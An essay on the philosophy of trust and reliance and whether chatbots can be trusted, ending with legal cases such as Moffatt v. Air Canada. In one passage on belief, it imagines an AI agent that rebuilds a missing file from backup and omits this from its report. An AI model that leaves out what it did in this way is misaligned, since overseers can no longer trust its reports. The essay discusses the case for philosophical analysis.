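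The other defence is that the navy also had an implicit commitment to the men on the raft. Kirton calls this ad hoc and says that the explicit rule cancelled any such commitment. This seems too quick, because a rule about who leaves the water first isn't obviously permission to let the others drown while the officers sit in lifeboats. A navy that asks men to risk their lives may well owe them more than is in its rulebook. The example works better as evidence about the feeling of betrayal than as a refutation of Hawley. But it does show how much her account depends on unstated commitments, which people may disagree about afterwards.

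### Trust as a low-risk bet

Some theorists see no need for an extra element. On what Jones calls *risk-assessment* views, people trust someone when they judge that the risk of relying on them is low, regardless of why that person will do what is expected. In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) trace this approach to Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could be rationally confident of each other's cooperation only if a powerful authority enforced promises. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka offers a modern version, defining trust as a bet about what other people will do.

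In Nickel and Vaesen's example, the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government is deciding whether to invite a man called Ron to join. Let *p* be the probability that Ron is loyal, *G* the gain if he is, and *L* the loss if he informs on the group. Inviting him is a good bet when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). The organiser therefore needs to be more than 90% sure of Ron if the loss would be nine times the gain, and more than 99% sure if it would be 99 times the gain.

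This explains why trust becomes harder to justify as the stakes rise. The view also lets social scientists treat trust as a choice under uncertainty and work out what happens when many people make that choice. It fits the organiser's situation too, and Nickel and Vaesen suggest she might do best to recruit relatives of existing members, since they have more to lose if they defect.

But on this view, a relative who keeps quiet only because an arrest would ruin him too is as trustworthy as a friend who keeps quiet out of loyalty, provided both are equally likely to keep quiet. The view also can't explain why the organiser would feel betrayed if Ron informed on her but only unlucky if a storm flooded the meeting place, since in both cases she took a risk and lost. It leaves out whatever is missing from reliance according to step 3 of Baier's argument.

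Russell Hardin tries to close the gap while still explaining trust by self-interest. He holds that I trust you when I think your interests *encapsulate* mine, typically because you want our relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He has an interest in the relationship and behaves reliably, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. Other self-interest theorists add shame and the fear of ostracism as penalties for letting people down. Kirton objects that only someone who already cares about belonging to a group would feel these penalties, and such a person isn't the self-interested person the theory assumes.

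Risk-assessment views also have some trouble explaining why close monitoring reduces trust. Nickel and Vaesen describe a client who hires a dredging company, then investigates its whole history, plans how to watch each stage of the work and takes out insurance. These steps lower the client's risk, so on this view the client should trust the company more. A defender could reply that trust is the client's estimate of the risk before taking any precautions. That reply seems reasonable, which leaves the view's failure to explain betrayal as its main problem. The view may still be right about trust in Faulkner's predictive sense.

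### Failures that don't betray

If trust is distinguished by the possibility of betrayal, what philosophers call *therapeutic trust* seems to be an exception. Parents who leave their teenagers in charge of the house for a weekend may think there is a good chance of a party, but hope that the experience will make them more responsible in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as an unusual kind of trust, one that the teenagers are likely to disappoint rather than betray. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is also awkward for the view that trusting someone means believing they will do what they are trusted to do.

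*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* resolves the puzzle by distinguishing trusting behaviour from the attitude of trust. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner he doesn't trust to keep a grip. He is trusting the partner when he grabs the hand, although his general attitude is distrust. The parents do something similar when they hand over the keys.

Walker's distinction also applies here. The parents expect the teenagers to look after the house, even though they don't predict that it will be undamaged after the weekend. If they come home to wine on the carpet, they may not be surprised, but they can still say, "You let us down." The plan depends on this expectation, because without it the teenagers would have nothing to live up to.

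Suppose the sister in the opening example gets up in good time and a lorry hits her car on the way. Her brother misses work, but it would be wrong of him to feel betrayed. Jones uses such accidents to object to Holton, because a readiness to feel betrayed doesn't determine when the feeling would be justified. The objection is less of a problem for Baier, who claims that a failure of trust *can* be a betrayal or a letdown, not that every failure is one. The brother was trusting his sister that morning because she could have let him down by staying in bed, whereas no failure of the alarm clock would have counted as letting him down.

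Many failures that are someone's fault don't amount to betrayal either. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives several examples, including a defender who leaves the near post unguarded when the goalkeeper was counting on him, and an author who misses a deadline agreed with a journal editor. The editor may well be resentful, but to feel betrayed she would need something more, such as learning that the author had finished the paper and sent it to a rival journal. The article concludes that betrayal occurs only in relationships that require loyalty, and that most philosophers have overlooked Baier's "or at least let down". This seems right. "Could they let me down?" is a better test of trust than "Could they betray me?", and it also fits everyday dealings with pharmacists or plumbers, which involve little loyalty.

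### Distrust

Distrusting people is also more than declining to rely on them. Hawley doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be insulting to say that she distrusts them about it. Someone may also avoid asking a busy colleague for help without distrusting him. D'Cruz adds in *Trust and Distrust* that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. He has neither attitude toward his colleagues as financial planners, presumably because the question has never come up.

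Distrusting someone involves criticizing them, so if you discover that you wrongly distrusted someone, you owe them an apology. You would owe them nothing if you had merely failed to notice that they were reliably sociable. The criticism is also why people dislike being distrusted even about things they would rather not be relied on for. D'Cruz mentions someone who enjoys bringing snacks to staff meetings. She doesn't want her colleagues to count on her for them, but she would be hurt if they thought her untrustworthy about it.

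Hawley defines distrust to match her account of trust, as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. D'Cruz doubts that this is enough. He imagines a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and expects them to break it, but it seems odd to say that he distrusts them, since he stands to profit. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to someone as a threat.

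People can also distrust someone and still rely on them, as the shoppers do if they suspect the shopkeeper but have nowhere else to buy food. They can even feel betrayed by someone they distrust. A woman who suspects that her husband is having an affair can still feel betrayed when she finds out that he is, because she expected fidelity of him even after she stopped believing he would be faithful. Kirton takes this to show that trust and distrust have a common content, which seems to explain why it makes no sense to trust or distrust an alarm clock.

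Most of the accounts agree on more than their disputes suggest, as the example of Kant's neighbours shows. Suppose they wanted to trust him to take his walk on time, not just rely on him to do so. For Baier, he would have to be punctual at least partly out of goodwill towards them. For Holton and Walker, the neighbours would have to hold him responsible for being on time. For Jones, McGeer and Pettit, he would have to know that they were counting on him and take that as a reason to be punctual. For Hawley, he would have to have a commitment to it, perhaps because he had let them come to depend on him. Only the risk-assessment view would require no change, since he was already reliable. With any of the other changes, a neighbour could ask Kant to explain himself if he slept in.

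## Whether a chatbot can be trusted or only relied on

Kant's neighbours could have come to trust him, because he was someone they could ask to explain himself. Many philosophers think no user can have that kind of relationship with a chatbot, however good its answers are.

1. Trust is fitting only towards something that can be responsible for coming through.
2. Chatbots cannot be responsible for what they tell people.
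3. So people can rely on chatbots, but it is a mistake to trust them.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes several arguments of this form. The arguments differ in what a trustworthy party must have, such as goodwill, other good motives or moral obligations towards the truster. A version based on responsibility has the advantage of not depending on goodwill, which most of Baier's critics think trust doesn't require.

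A person who wants to hurt you is untrustworthy, but on this argument a chatbot is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number has no colour. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

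The conclusion also doesn't mean that nobody trusts chatbots. Pritchard thinks people often trust generative AI as they would a person, because it answers as a person would. In his view, they have fallen for the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding. The argument is also separate from concerns about errors. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, distinguishes the claim that we cannot trust such systems from the claim that we should not because they are too dangerous. Someone could accept the standard argument and still think that a chatbot's medical answers are better than most doctors'.

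### Vouching for an answer

One reason to accept the argument comes from what people do when they tell each other things. An article in The Conversation compares three theories of testimony, the philosophers' word for what we learn by being told. Suppose a friend says that it's raining. On one theory, you are justified in believing her only if you have reason to think her report is reliable, for example because she has just been outside. On another, you are justified as long as you have no reason to doubt her. Either way, you could be treating her much like a rain gauge. On the *assurance view*, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, which no gauge can do, and her guarantee gives you a further reason to believe it.

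The article supports the assurance view with the case of a lucky guess. If your friend was only guessing about the rain and happened to be right, you may feel let down even though you come to no harm, because her guarantee was empty. You would not feel let down in this way by a broken gauge stuck at the correct reading. The article concludes that ChatGPT offers no guarantee, because it can't take responsibility for what it says. It can therefore make false statements but can't lie. The article is about an early version of ChatGPT, but its argument would also apply to a more accurate one, since even an excellent rain gauge doesn't vouch for its readings.

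Chatbots do some of what people do when someone calls them to account, though. If the woman with the cold goes back and complains, the chatbot, unlike a rain gauge, will probably apologise, explain the mistake and correct its advice. But the explanation may not describe how the chatbot arrived at its first answer, and the apology may not change what it tells the next person who asks. A pharmacist who vouches for the same advice accepts that he may have to explain himself, make amends and be more careful in future. So there is a good case that the chatbot only produces the words of an assurance, whether or not it has a mind.

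### Saying what one believes

Pritchard holds that an informant is trustworthy only if they present information they believe to be true. A liar fails this condition even if they are mistaken about the facts and tell the truth by accident.

His main example, which he borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is less obvious. A science teacher is privately a creationist, but she teaches evolution very well because that's her job. Her lessons are accurate, and her pupils can and should rely on them. One pupil, inspired by her teaching, gives up the creationist beliefs he was raised with, then finds out that she never believed what she taught. Pritchard thinks the pupil would feel betrayed, and that the teacher is therefore not a trustworthy informant, however reliable she is.

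Pritchard regards this as a very modest condition. We usually expect more, since a car salesman can betray a buyer's trust without saying anything false, by leaving her mistaken belief about the car uncorrected. But generative AI can't meet even the modest condition if, as Pritchard argues, it has no beliefs. A liar could have told you what he believes, so Pritchard thinks generative AI is in this respect more like a thermometer than a liar.

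The teacher example doesn't clearly support the condition, because whether she was trustworthy depends on what the pupil trusted her to do. If he trusted her to teach the accepted science accurately, she did so, and on Hawley's commitment account she could be a trustworthy science teacher. If he also took her to be sharing her own view of where life came from, she misled him. He might well feel betrayed, since he changed his religious beliefs partly because he thought she held that view.

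We also trust some people to say things they don't believe. A doctor trusts a hospital interpreter who says "I have a pain in my chest", even though the interpreter doesn't believe that she has one. Pritchard could reply that she isn't presenting the information as her own. That seems right, but it limits the belief condition to people who speak for themselves. A chatbot that reproduces a passage from a leaflet is rather like the interpreter. When it tells the woman that her two medicines are fine together, it is more like the teacher, so the condition would apply to most of the answers people ask chatbots for.

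### Honesty

Developers often say that they want their chatbots to be honest. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that this implies something like the claim that people can trust the chatbots, and that the word "honest" therefore doesn't suit every AI system.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues start by showing that honesty is more than saying what you believe. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when he met his persecutors, who asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed on. His answer was true and he believed it, but he was misleading them. They propose that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust you to cooperate in whatever you are doing together. The reasons have to be good, so a swindler who wins a victim's trust by being helpful isn't acting honestly.

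Honest speakers also have to consider what the listener might lose. In one example, Norma has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. She would happily act on this belief herself, but she knows her beliefs are occasionally wrong, and Bob is asking because he wants to go on a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. If she tells him flatly that it won't rain, she is less than fully honest, because she has reason to think he wouldn't rely on her evidence if he knew how strong it was. The same applies to a pharmacist who says two medicines are safe together when she thinks they probably are.

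Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define honesty by its connection with trust, and they think that trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. They conclude that only something it is appropriate to treat as a person can be honest or dishonest. They take no position on whether an AI system could be a person, but they argue that developers have to be consistent. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its chatbot Claude to have, discusses Claude much as one would discuss a person, so Anthropic can consistently ask Claude to be honest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to make their proposed "Scientist AI" safe partly by preventing it from being an agent. Such a system could be reliable, as a calculator is, but on Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' account it could not be honest.

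Much of this conclusion follows from the paper's definition of honesty. Owain Evans and colleagues, whom the paper criticises, call an AI system honest if it believes whatever it states. Such a system would need beliefs but wouldn't have to be a person. A developer could also train a chatbot to be as careful as Norma about what its users stand to lose. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would have to say that this wasn't honesty unless it was also apt to treat the chatbot as a person, but users would benefit either way. So when a company claims that its chatbot is honest, we may learn how the chatbot tends to answer without learning whether it is fitting to trust it.

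### Trusting a rope

Other philosophers reject the standard argument's starting point, that trust is fitting only towards something responsible. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks we can trust a climbing rope, the ground, or our own memory. On his account, trusting something to do a task means having an unquestioning attitude towards whether it will do it. We are disposed to accept straight away that it will, and to resist reopening the question. Trust can survive an occasional doubt, as long as doubting doesn't become the normal response.

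A beginner climber halfway up a wall relies on her rope to save her life. She may have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use. But she can't stop thinking about whether hers will hold, so in Nguyen's sense she doesn't yet trust it. In one training method, climbers jump off from a little higher each time until being caught by the rope becomes boring. They learn little about ropes from the later falls, but they stop wondering about the rope and can give their full attention to the climb.

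Nguyen noticed the same difference after another driver lost control of a car and hit him head-on. He kept driving, so he still relied on other drivers, and he thought no worse of the average driver. But he could no longer drive without worrying about what other drivers would do.

Nguyen answers the objection that a rope can't betray anyone by pointing out that people do talk of being betrayed by their failing memories, or by the ground after an earthquake. He thinks this is more than a figure of speech. He argues that when we stop questioning something, we let it work almost as a part of ourselves. A person is annoyed when her bookshelf collapses, but she reacts much more sharply when her car's steering fails, because she had been using the car almost as an extension of her body. Nguyen compares this reaction to alienation and considers it closely related to the betrayal we feel when people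 fail us.

His account describes an important difference in how people use chatbots. The office worker who pasted a summary of an email thread into his reply trusted the chatbot in this sense if he generally accepts its summaries without wondering whether they are complete. A colleague who uses the same chatbot just as often but is suspicious of each summary relies on it without trusting it. Neither needs a view on whether the chatbot is responsible for its mistakes.

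But people may react sharply to failing steering simply because they are shocked. Nobody holds the steering morally responsible, and Nguyen says he isn't trying to show that simple objects deserve moral criticism. He also doesn't want to replace accounts like Baier's. He thinks there are at least two forms of trust, and that not questioning is one of them. Someone who accepts this can still hold that the other form is appropriate only towards something that can be held responsible, and that a chatbot, like a rope, can't be.

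Nguyen also rejects the idea that trust needs an assurance. You could follow a stranger across dangerous ground, stepping exactly where he steps, even though he doesn't know you are there. Nguyen counts this as trust if you do it without hesitation. Baier and Walker would say that you are only relying on the stranger, as Kant's neighbours relied on Kant, and that you would have no complaint if he led you into a bog.

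### Trust as a property of reliance

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also wants an account of trust that fits machines. He suggests that trust is a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree, rather than a separate relationship, so whenever we rely on something we also trust it to some extent. In general, the less we monitor it, the more we trust it.

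He imagines a lung specialist called Bob who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all rely on the system appropriately and equally well, but Bob takes much longer over each decision. He rereads the system's documentation, compares it with the latest research, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has had an engineer build him a special interface. He trusts the system less than his colleagues do, which makes his reliance less efficient.

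Monitoring alone can't show how much someone trusts a system, because a hospital might require everyone to carry out the same checks. Ferrario therefore also considers how confident the user is that the system will succeed and what the user expects to gain if it does. Bob could come to trust the system more as he becomes surer that it works, even if the rules never let him check it less.

This has a practical advantage, since researchers can time someone's checks more easily than they can find out whether that person would feel betrayed. But how much people check can be misleading on its own. The traveller with the nut allergy didn't check his chatbot's translation because he couldn't, and he may have been anxious about every mouthful. Ferrario can say that the traveller's low confidence reduces his trust, but a single measure of trust would then combine how much someone checks, how sure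 they are and how much they hope to gain. Two people could score the same even though one rarely checks the chatbot because she is sure of it and the other checks more but has more to gain. Someone who wanted to correct their behaviour would need to know these differences.

Ferrario's proposal also doesn't answer the main point of the standard argument, since the AI system doesn't become responsible for Bob's diagnoses when he stops checking. Ferrario would not mind, because he doubts that accounts of trust between people are the right place to start with machines. He even suggests that trust may have to "pass the torch" to reliance in this field.

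### What a chatbot is supposed to do

Simion and Kelp (2023) offer a more direct challenge in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions.

They take the heart as their model. Hearts exist today partly because they pumped blood in our ancestors, so pumping blood is what a heart is *for*. A heart that beats too slowly to do this properly is malfunctioning, meaning it fails to do what it should. Artefacts can get functions in a similar way, through a history of success, or from their designers. A system for diagnosing cancer should recognise tumours, and the more strongly it is disposed to do so, the more trustworthy it is at that task. It doesn't need goodwill or any other psychological trait to be trustworthy in this sense.

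Critics objected that this would mean an AI system could betray us. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that it might, and that this isn't absurd. They point to Hawley's example of a colleague whose extra lunch you can predict but not demand. If that difference in expectation separates trust from reliance, they argue, then we can trust AI systems, because their functions entitle us to expect things of them in the normative sense too. And if it is impossible to trust a machine, then people who say they trust their own car but not their neighbour's rusty one are making a mistake that a theory of trust would have to explain.

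Kelp and Simion also doubt that trust requires any risk of betrayal. Their example is the motto "In God we trust". Someone who believes that God is perfectly good and all-powerful sees no such risk, yet surely trusts God. This is a problem for anyone who defines trust as vulnerability to betrayal, but less so for anyone who thinks trust depends on responsibility, because the believer may think that God has made promises and is certain to keep them.

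Kelp and Simion's argument about expectations seems to depend on two uses of "should". A kettle should switch itself off when the water boils. This is more than a predictive expectation, because if the kettle stays on, the fault is in the kettle and not in our prediction. But it isn't the kind of demand that makes blame fitting, since nobody thinks the kettle has wronged them. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, raises the related objection that an AI system can have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the norm applies only when the system is working in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs hasn't failed to meet any obligation. This explains when a satnav is at fault, but not why it should answer for the fault, which the standard argument says a machine can't do.

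Their account is also hard to apply to chatbots because it's hard to say what a chatbot's function is. The philosopher J. Adam Carter makes this point about YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could perform that function perfectly by feeding them conspiracy theories, and it would then count as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy only *at keeping people watching*. That is fair, but if a chatbot's habits survived training because the people rating its replies liked them, then on the historical account of functions, one of its functions may be to give answers that people like. It could be very trustworthy at that and still tell the woman with the cold something false about painkillers.

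The developer's intentions may help, since companies say they want accurate answers. But they also want chatbots to tell stories, play characters and argue for views on request. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think this leaves the social role of AI systems underspecified, so it's unclear which norms of honesty apply to them. People know what to expect of a pharmacist's advice because of his role, but a chatbot may act as a pharmacist in one message and as a novelist's assistant in the next.

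### Belief and responsibility in current models

The standard argument also depends on what chatbots are like. Pritchard argues that they have no beliefs because they don't understand the language they produce, and nothing can believe what it doesn't understand. In his view, training on huge amounts of human writing makes them good at imitating thought, but doesn't give them this understanding. He cites work published between 2019 and 2025 in support and notes that some researchers disagree. The older work is poor evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

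How a system learned something doesn't settle what it learned. Children begin arithmetic by copying, but a child who can do sums she has never seen before is no longer just copying. Similarly, "mimicry" is a poor description of what a model does when it finds a new proof and the proof checker Lean accepts every step, since Lean checks the logic regardless of whether the proof sounds like a mathematician's. This doesn't show that the model believes the theorem, because a program might be able to reason without having anything we would call a belief.

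That depends partly on what counts as a belief. On an undemanding view, a belief is a state that carries information, guides what its owner says and does, and changes with the evidence. Suppose an agent looks for a file, finds it missing, rebuilds the data from a backup and doesn't mention this in its report. It treated the file as missing when it decided what to do, so on this view it believed the file was missing. Its report is then a little like the car salesman's silence. On a more demanding view, belief also requires real understanding, or perhaps consciousness, and the agent's behaviour alone won't show that it has either.

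Recent work on AI honesty often assumes something like the undemanding view. Evans and colleagues worry that a system allowed to say only what it believes will have an incentive to believe whatever it would be useful to say. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think it's at least plausible that a system could find ways to influence its own beliefs like this. Both points assume that AI systems can have beliefs, so Pritchard's claim that they can't is far from generally accepted.

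Even on the undemanding view, some of a chatbot's statements may not express beliefs. If it answers that two medicines are safe together, reverses its answer when the user objects, and reverses it again when she objects again, there may be no settled state behind any of the three replies. Researchers can look for such states by asking the same question in different words, or by comparing what an agent reports with what it did. The results could easily differ between models, or between subjects such as chemistry and local history, so there may be no general answer to whether chatbots believe what they say.

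But a chatbot could have beliefs and still not be responsible for what it says. A three-year-old who tells her brother that the tablets are sweets may well believe it, but nobody would hold her responsible as they would an adult. To be responsible, it seems you must at least understand that other people are counting on you and be able to treat that as a reason when deciding what to say.

A chatbot, unlike a rope, can respond to being told that someone depends on it. A rope holds no tighter when a climber says that she's frightened, but a good chatbot will answer more carefully if a user says that she has already taken six doses today and has nobody else to ask. This matters for Al, who argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trust has a particular function that is missing between people and AI systems. According to Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*,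 the idea is that other people, unlike artefacts, can be motivated by the trust we place in them. It is hard to tell, though, whether a chatbot that changes its answer is treating the user's dependence as a reason or only responding to some extra words.

A more basic difficulty is identifying what the woman would be holding responsible. One model may be in a huge number of conversations at once. If she complains in a new conversation, the model may have no record of what it told her. Some products save notes about a user's earlier conversations, but these don't usually affect what the model tells anyone else. A pharmacist who learns that his advice nearly poisoned someone can be more careful with every later customer. When a chatbot makes the same mistake, the developer usually has to make any lasting change for other users.

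People hold each other responsible partly because someone who accepts blame can make amends and act differently afterwards. Most chatbots can do very little of this, which seems a better reason than lack of belief for thinking that current chatbots can't be responsible. But this limit comes from how companies now build them. It would be harder to decide whether a system could be responsible if it remembered its mistakes and changed how it treated everyone because of them.

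### Disputes about chatbots and disputes about a word

We can test whether people disagree about chatbots or only about the word "trust" by restating their views without it. Nguyen and Baier could still agree that climbers stop worrying about their ropes, and that a rope which breaks has not wronged anybody. It's hard to find a fact about ropes, or chatbots, on which they would differ. Ferrario and his opponents can likewise agree on how much Bob checks and how sure he is, and that the AI system isn't to blame for his mistakes.

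Dropping the word "trustworthy" would not settle the dispute with Simion and Kelp. They would still hold that functions create obligations, and Choi would still deny it. Learning more about chatbots would probably not resolve this disagreement about obligations. Whether a chatbot has stable beliefs, or can change its behavior after a mistake, is a question about chatbots, and the answer may change as companies develop them.

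Viehoff objects to treating the disagreement over trust as harmless. Suppose Kant's neighbours had stopped thinking about whether he would be on time. They would trust him on Nguyen's account but not on Baier's, so at most one of these can be a correct account of trust in general. Conversely, a surgeon may hold a nurse responsible for counting the swabs correctly, while the surgeon also counts them because the rules require it. The surgeon could then trust the nurse on Baier's account but not on Nguyen's.

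Viehoff suggests asking which concept of trust it would be better to have, and he sets four tests. A good concept should mark a useful difference between trust and reliance, explain why trusting can be sensible and helps people cooperate, fit the way people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He finds that a concept limited to full agents and one that also covers objects can each do well on all four tests, as long as everyone uses the same one consistently.

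In practice, users don't keep the two senses of "trust" separate, and this is the main argument for applying the word only to people. Someone might say she trusts a chatbot because she no longer checks it, and then begin to expect from it the concern she would expect from a friend. Al also worries that talk of trusting AI suggests that the system shares responsibility with the company that built it, or even takes over that responsibility. Zanotti and colleagues would keep two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, which could work if users were careful to say which they meant.

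Viehoff thinks these worries are reasonable but not decisive, because defenders of a narrow meaning of "trust" have overlooked a problem with it. If a chatbot isn't the kind of thing people can trust, they can't distrust it either. A patient who says "I don't trust that thing" about her hospital's new chatbot would then be making the same mistake as someone who calls it trustworthy.

The patient can make her complaint in other words. She can say that the chatbot is unreliable or that she is wary of it, and if she suspects the people behind it, she can say she distrusts them in the ordinary sense. So restricting "trust" to its narrow meaning probably does little harm in a discussion where everyone has agreed to it, but it may do more in public debate. Companies will keep advertising "trusted" AI whatever philosophers decide, and if their critics alone stopped using the word, patients like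 her would lose the plainest way to object.

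## Who answers for what a chatbot says

A patient who says "I don't trust that thing" about her hospital's chatbot may doubt that the hospital chose it for her benefit, or that the company behind it tested it properly, even if she has nothing against the software. Hospitals and companies can explain themselves and make amends, so she can trust or distrust them even in the narrow sense. Possibly nobody answers for what a chatbot says, but there are usually three candidates: the developer that trained the model, the business that put it on a website, and any person who passes the answer on.

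### Trusting the makers

For the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, the designers are the obvious candidates to answer for what a chatbot says. As Nguyen reports his view, people can have more than a practical relationship with a designed object because they are willing to hold its designers to account when it fails. Someone who feels betrayed by a broken iPhone is reacting to the company that made it. On this view, the woman with the cold could trust "the chatbot" without misunderstanding what chatbots are, provided she was counting on its developer to have taken care over questions about medicines.

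Nguyen replies that some artefacts, such as machine-learning systems, are now beyond their makers' ability to understand or control. He also argues that whether to trust a particular object is often a different question from whether to trust its manufacturer. A climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions.

The first reply clearly applies to chatbots. Nobody at the developer decided that the cold remedy and the painkillers were fine together, and perhaps nobody there could explain why the model gave that answer. But people often answer for things they don't fully understand. A brewer is responsible for a bad batch even if he can't explain the biochemistry of yeast. His customers expect him to test his beer, act on complaints and stop selling it if it makes people ill, and a developer can do the same with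 a chatbot. Nguyen's point does limit what the woman can trust the developer for. She can trust it to have taken care, but hardly to have got this answer right, since nobody there considered her question.

The second reply fits ropes better than chatbots. A rope maker loses control of a rope once a climber buys it, whereas most developers run their chatbots on their own computers and can correct or withdraw them overnight. Open models, which anyone can download and retrain, are more like old ropes. The original developer can't reasonably answer for everything a stranger's retraining does.

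Still, Nguyen is right that there are two questions. The woman might think highly of the developer yet still have good reason to doubt this answer, because she forgot to mention how many doses she had taken. Someone else might think the company cares only about money and still rely on its chatbot to correct his spelling. Goldberg can explain whom each of them could blame, but they also need to know whether the answer is right.

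### "Can make mistakes"

A developer might print a warning under every reply that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If trust depends on a commitment, as Hawley thinks, the developer may seem to have refused to make one.

As a statement of fact, the line lowers a predictive expectation, so the woman should be less sure of the answer. It doesn't remove the normative expectation, because we can demand care from people who admit they can make mistakes. A pharmacy that put up a sign saying "Our staff can make mistakes" would still owe its customers the right tablets.

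The line could also mean "Don't count on us." A friend who says "I think the shop shuts at six, but don't rely on me" has declined to vouch for the time, so you have little to complain about if it's closed. But a company that promotes its chatbot for health questions is advertising a service, which your friend wasn't. It has made some commitment to answer those questions carefully, and it can't cancel all of that in small print.

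So a general warning plausibly withdraws any guarantee that a particular answer is right, but not the commitment to take reasonable care. A more specific warning could withdraw more. If the woman had seen "Do not use this chatbot to work out doses" when she asked about her tablets, she would have had much less reason to feel let down.

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) suggests that warnings may even make people more willing to depend on chatbots, because they "preserve formal responsibility while leaving practical reliance intact". The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. If this is right, users become formally responsible but check the chatbot's answers no more than before.

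Developers' own documents give users mixed guidance. OpenAI has told users in its terms of use not to treat its chatbot's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. But its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, calls for care that would make reliance more reasonable. The models should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and be more cautious when the stakes are high and the user may rely on them too much.

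In the version of its constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude. It says that businesses building products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use in those products when they accept Anthropic's policies. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who just wants working code doesn't need a programming lesson, but someone who has asked to improve their skills may. Anthropic compares depending on Claude with depending on a doctor or an encyclopedia that one can't check. It thinks this can be healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to whether it is.

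These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. They don't offer compensation for bad answers, but they do give users a standard to hold the companies to. A company that trains its chatbot to deserve reliance has made something like a commitment, which it partly disowns by telling users not to rely on the chatbot.

### An airline's chatbot

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot says without first defining trust. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's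 issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel.

Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for a little over 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's description of the argument, though news reports and commentators often attribute it to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part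 of the website and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

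The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer, although the airline had never promised that its chatbot would be accurate. This is close to Hawley's view that people can acquire commitments through their roles. A prominent warning might have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable, but the tribunal had none to consider, so the decision doesn't settle whether one would have helped the airline. Air Canada cited its contract terms but never produced them.

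### Later decisions about companies

Two German courts considered the argument about warnings more directly in May 2026, when companies told them that users already know AI makes mistakes.

The first case concerned Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked its chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor has that qualification. In the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot worked autonomously. A contractor had built the chatbot, which the company said was trained on its own website text. That text contained no such claim. But the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as it showed after the complaint by having someone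 add an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

Aesthetify also argued that customers know chatbots can be wrong and would check their answers. The judges knew of no general experience to support this. They thought that many consumers put particular trust in a computer's answers because they see machines as less fallible than people. They cited no measurements for this claim, which is about perceived reliability rather than trust in the narrow sense. They also thought that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. This point is strong, because a company that offers a chatbot expecting people to rely on it is poorly placed to argue that nobody should have done so.

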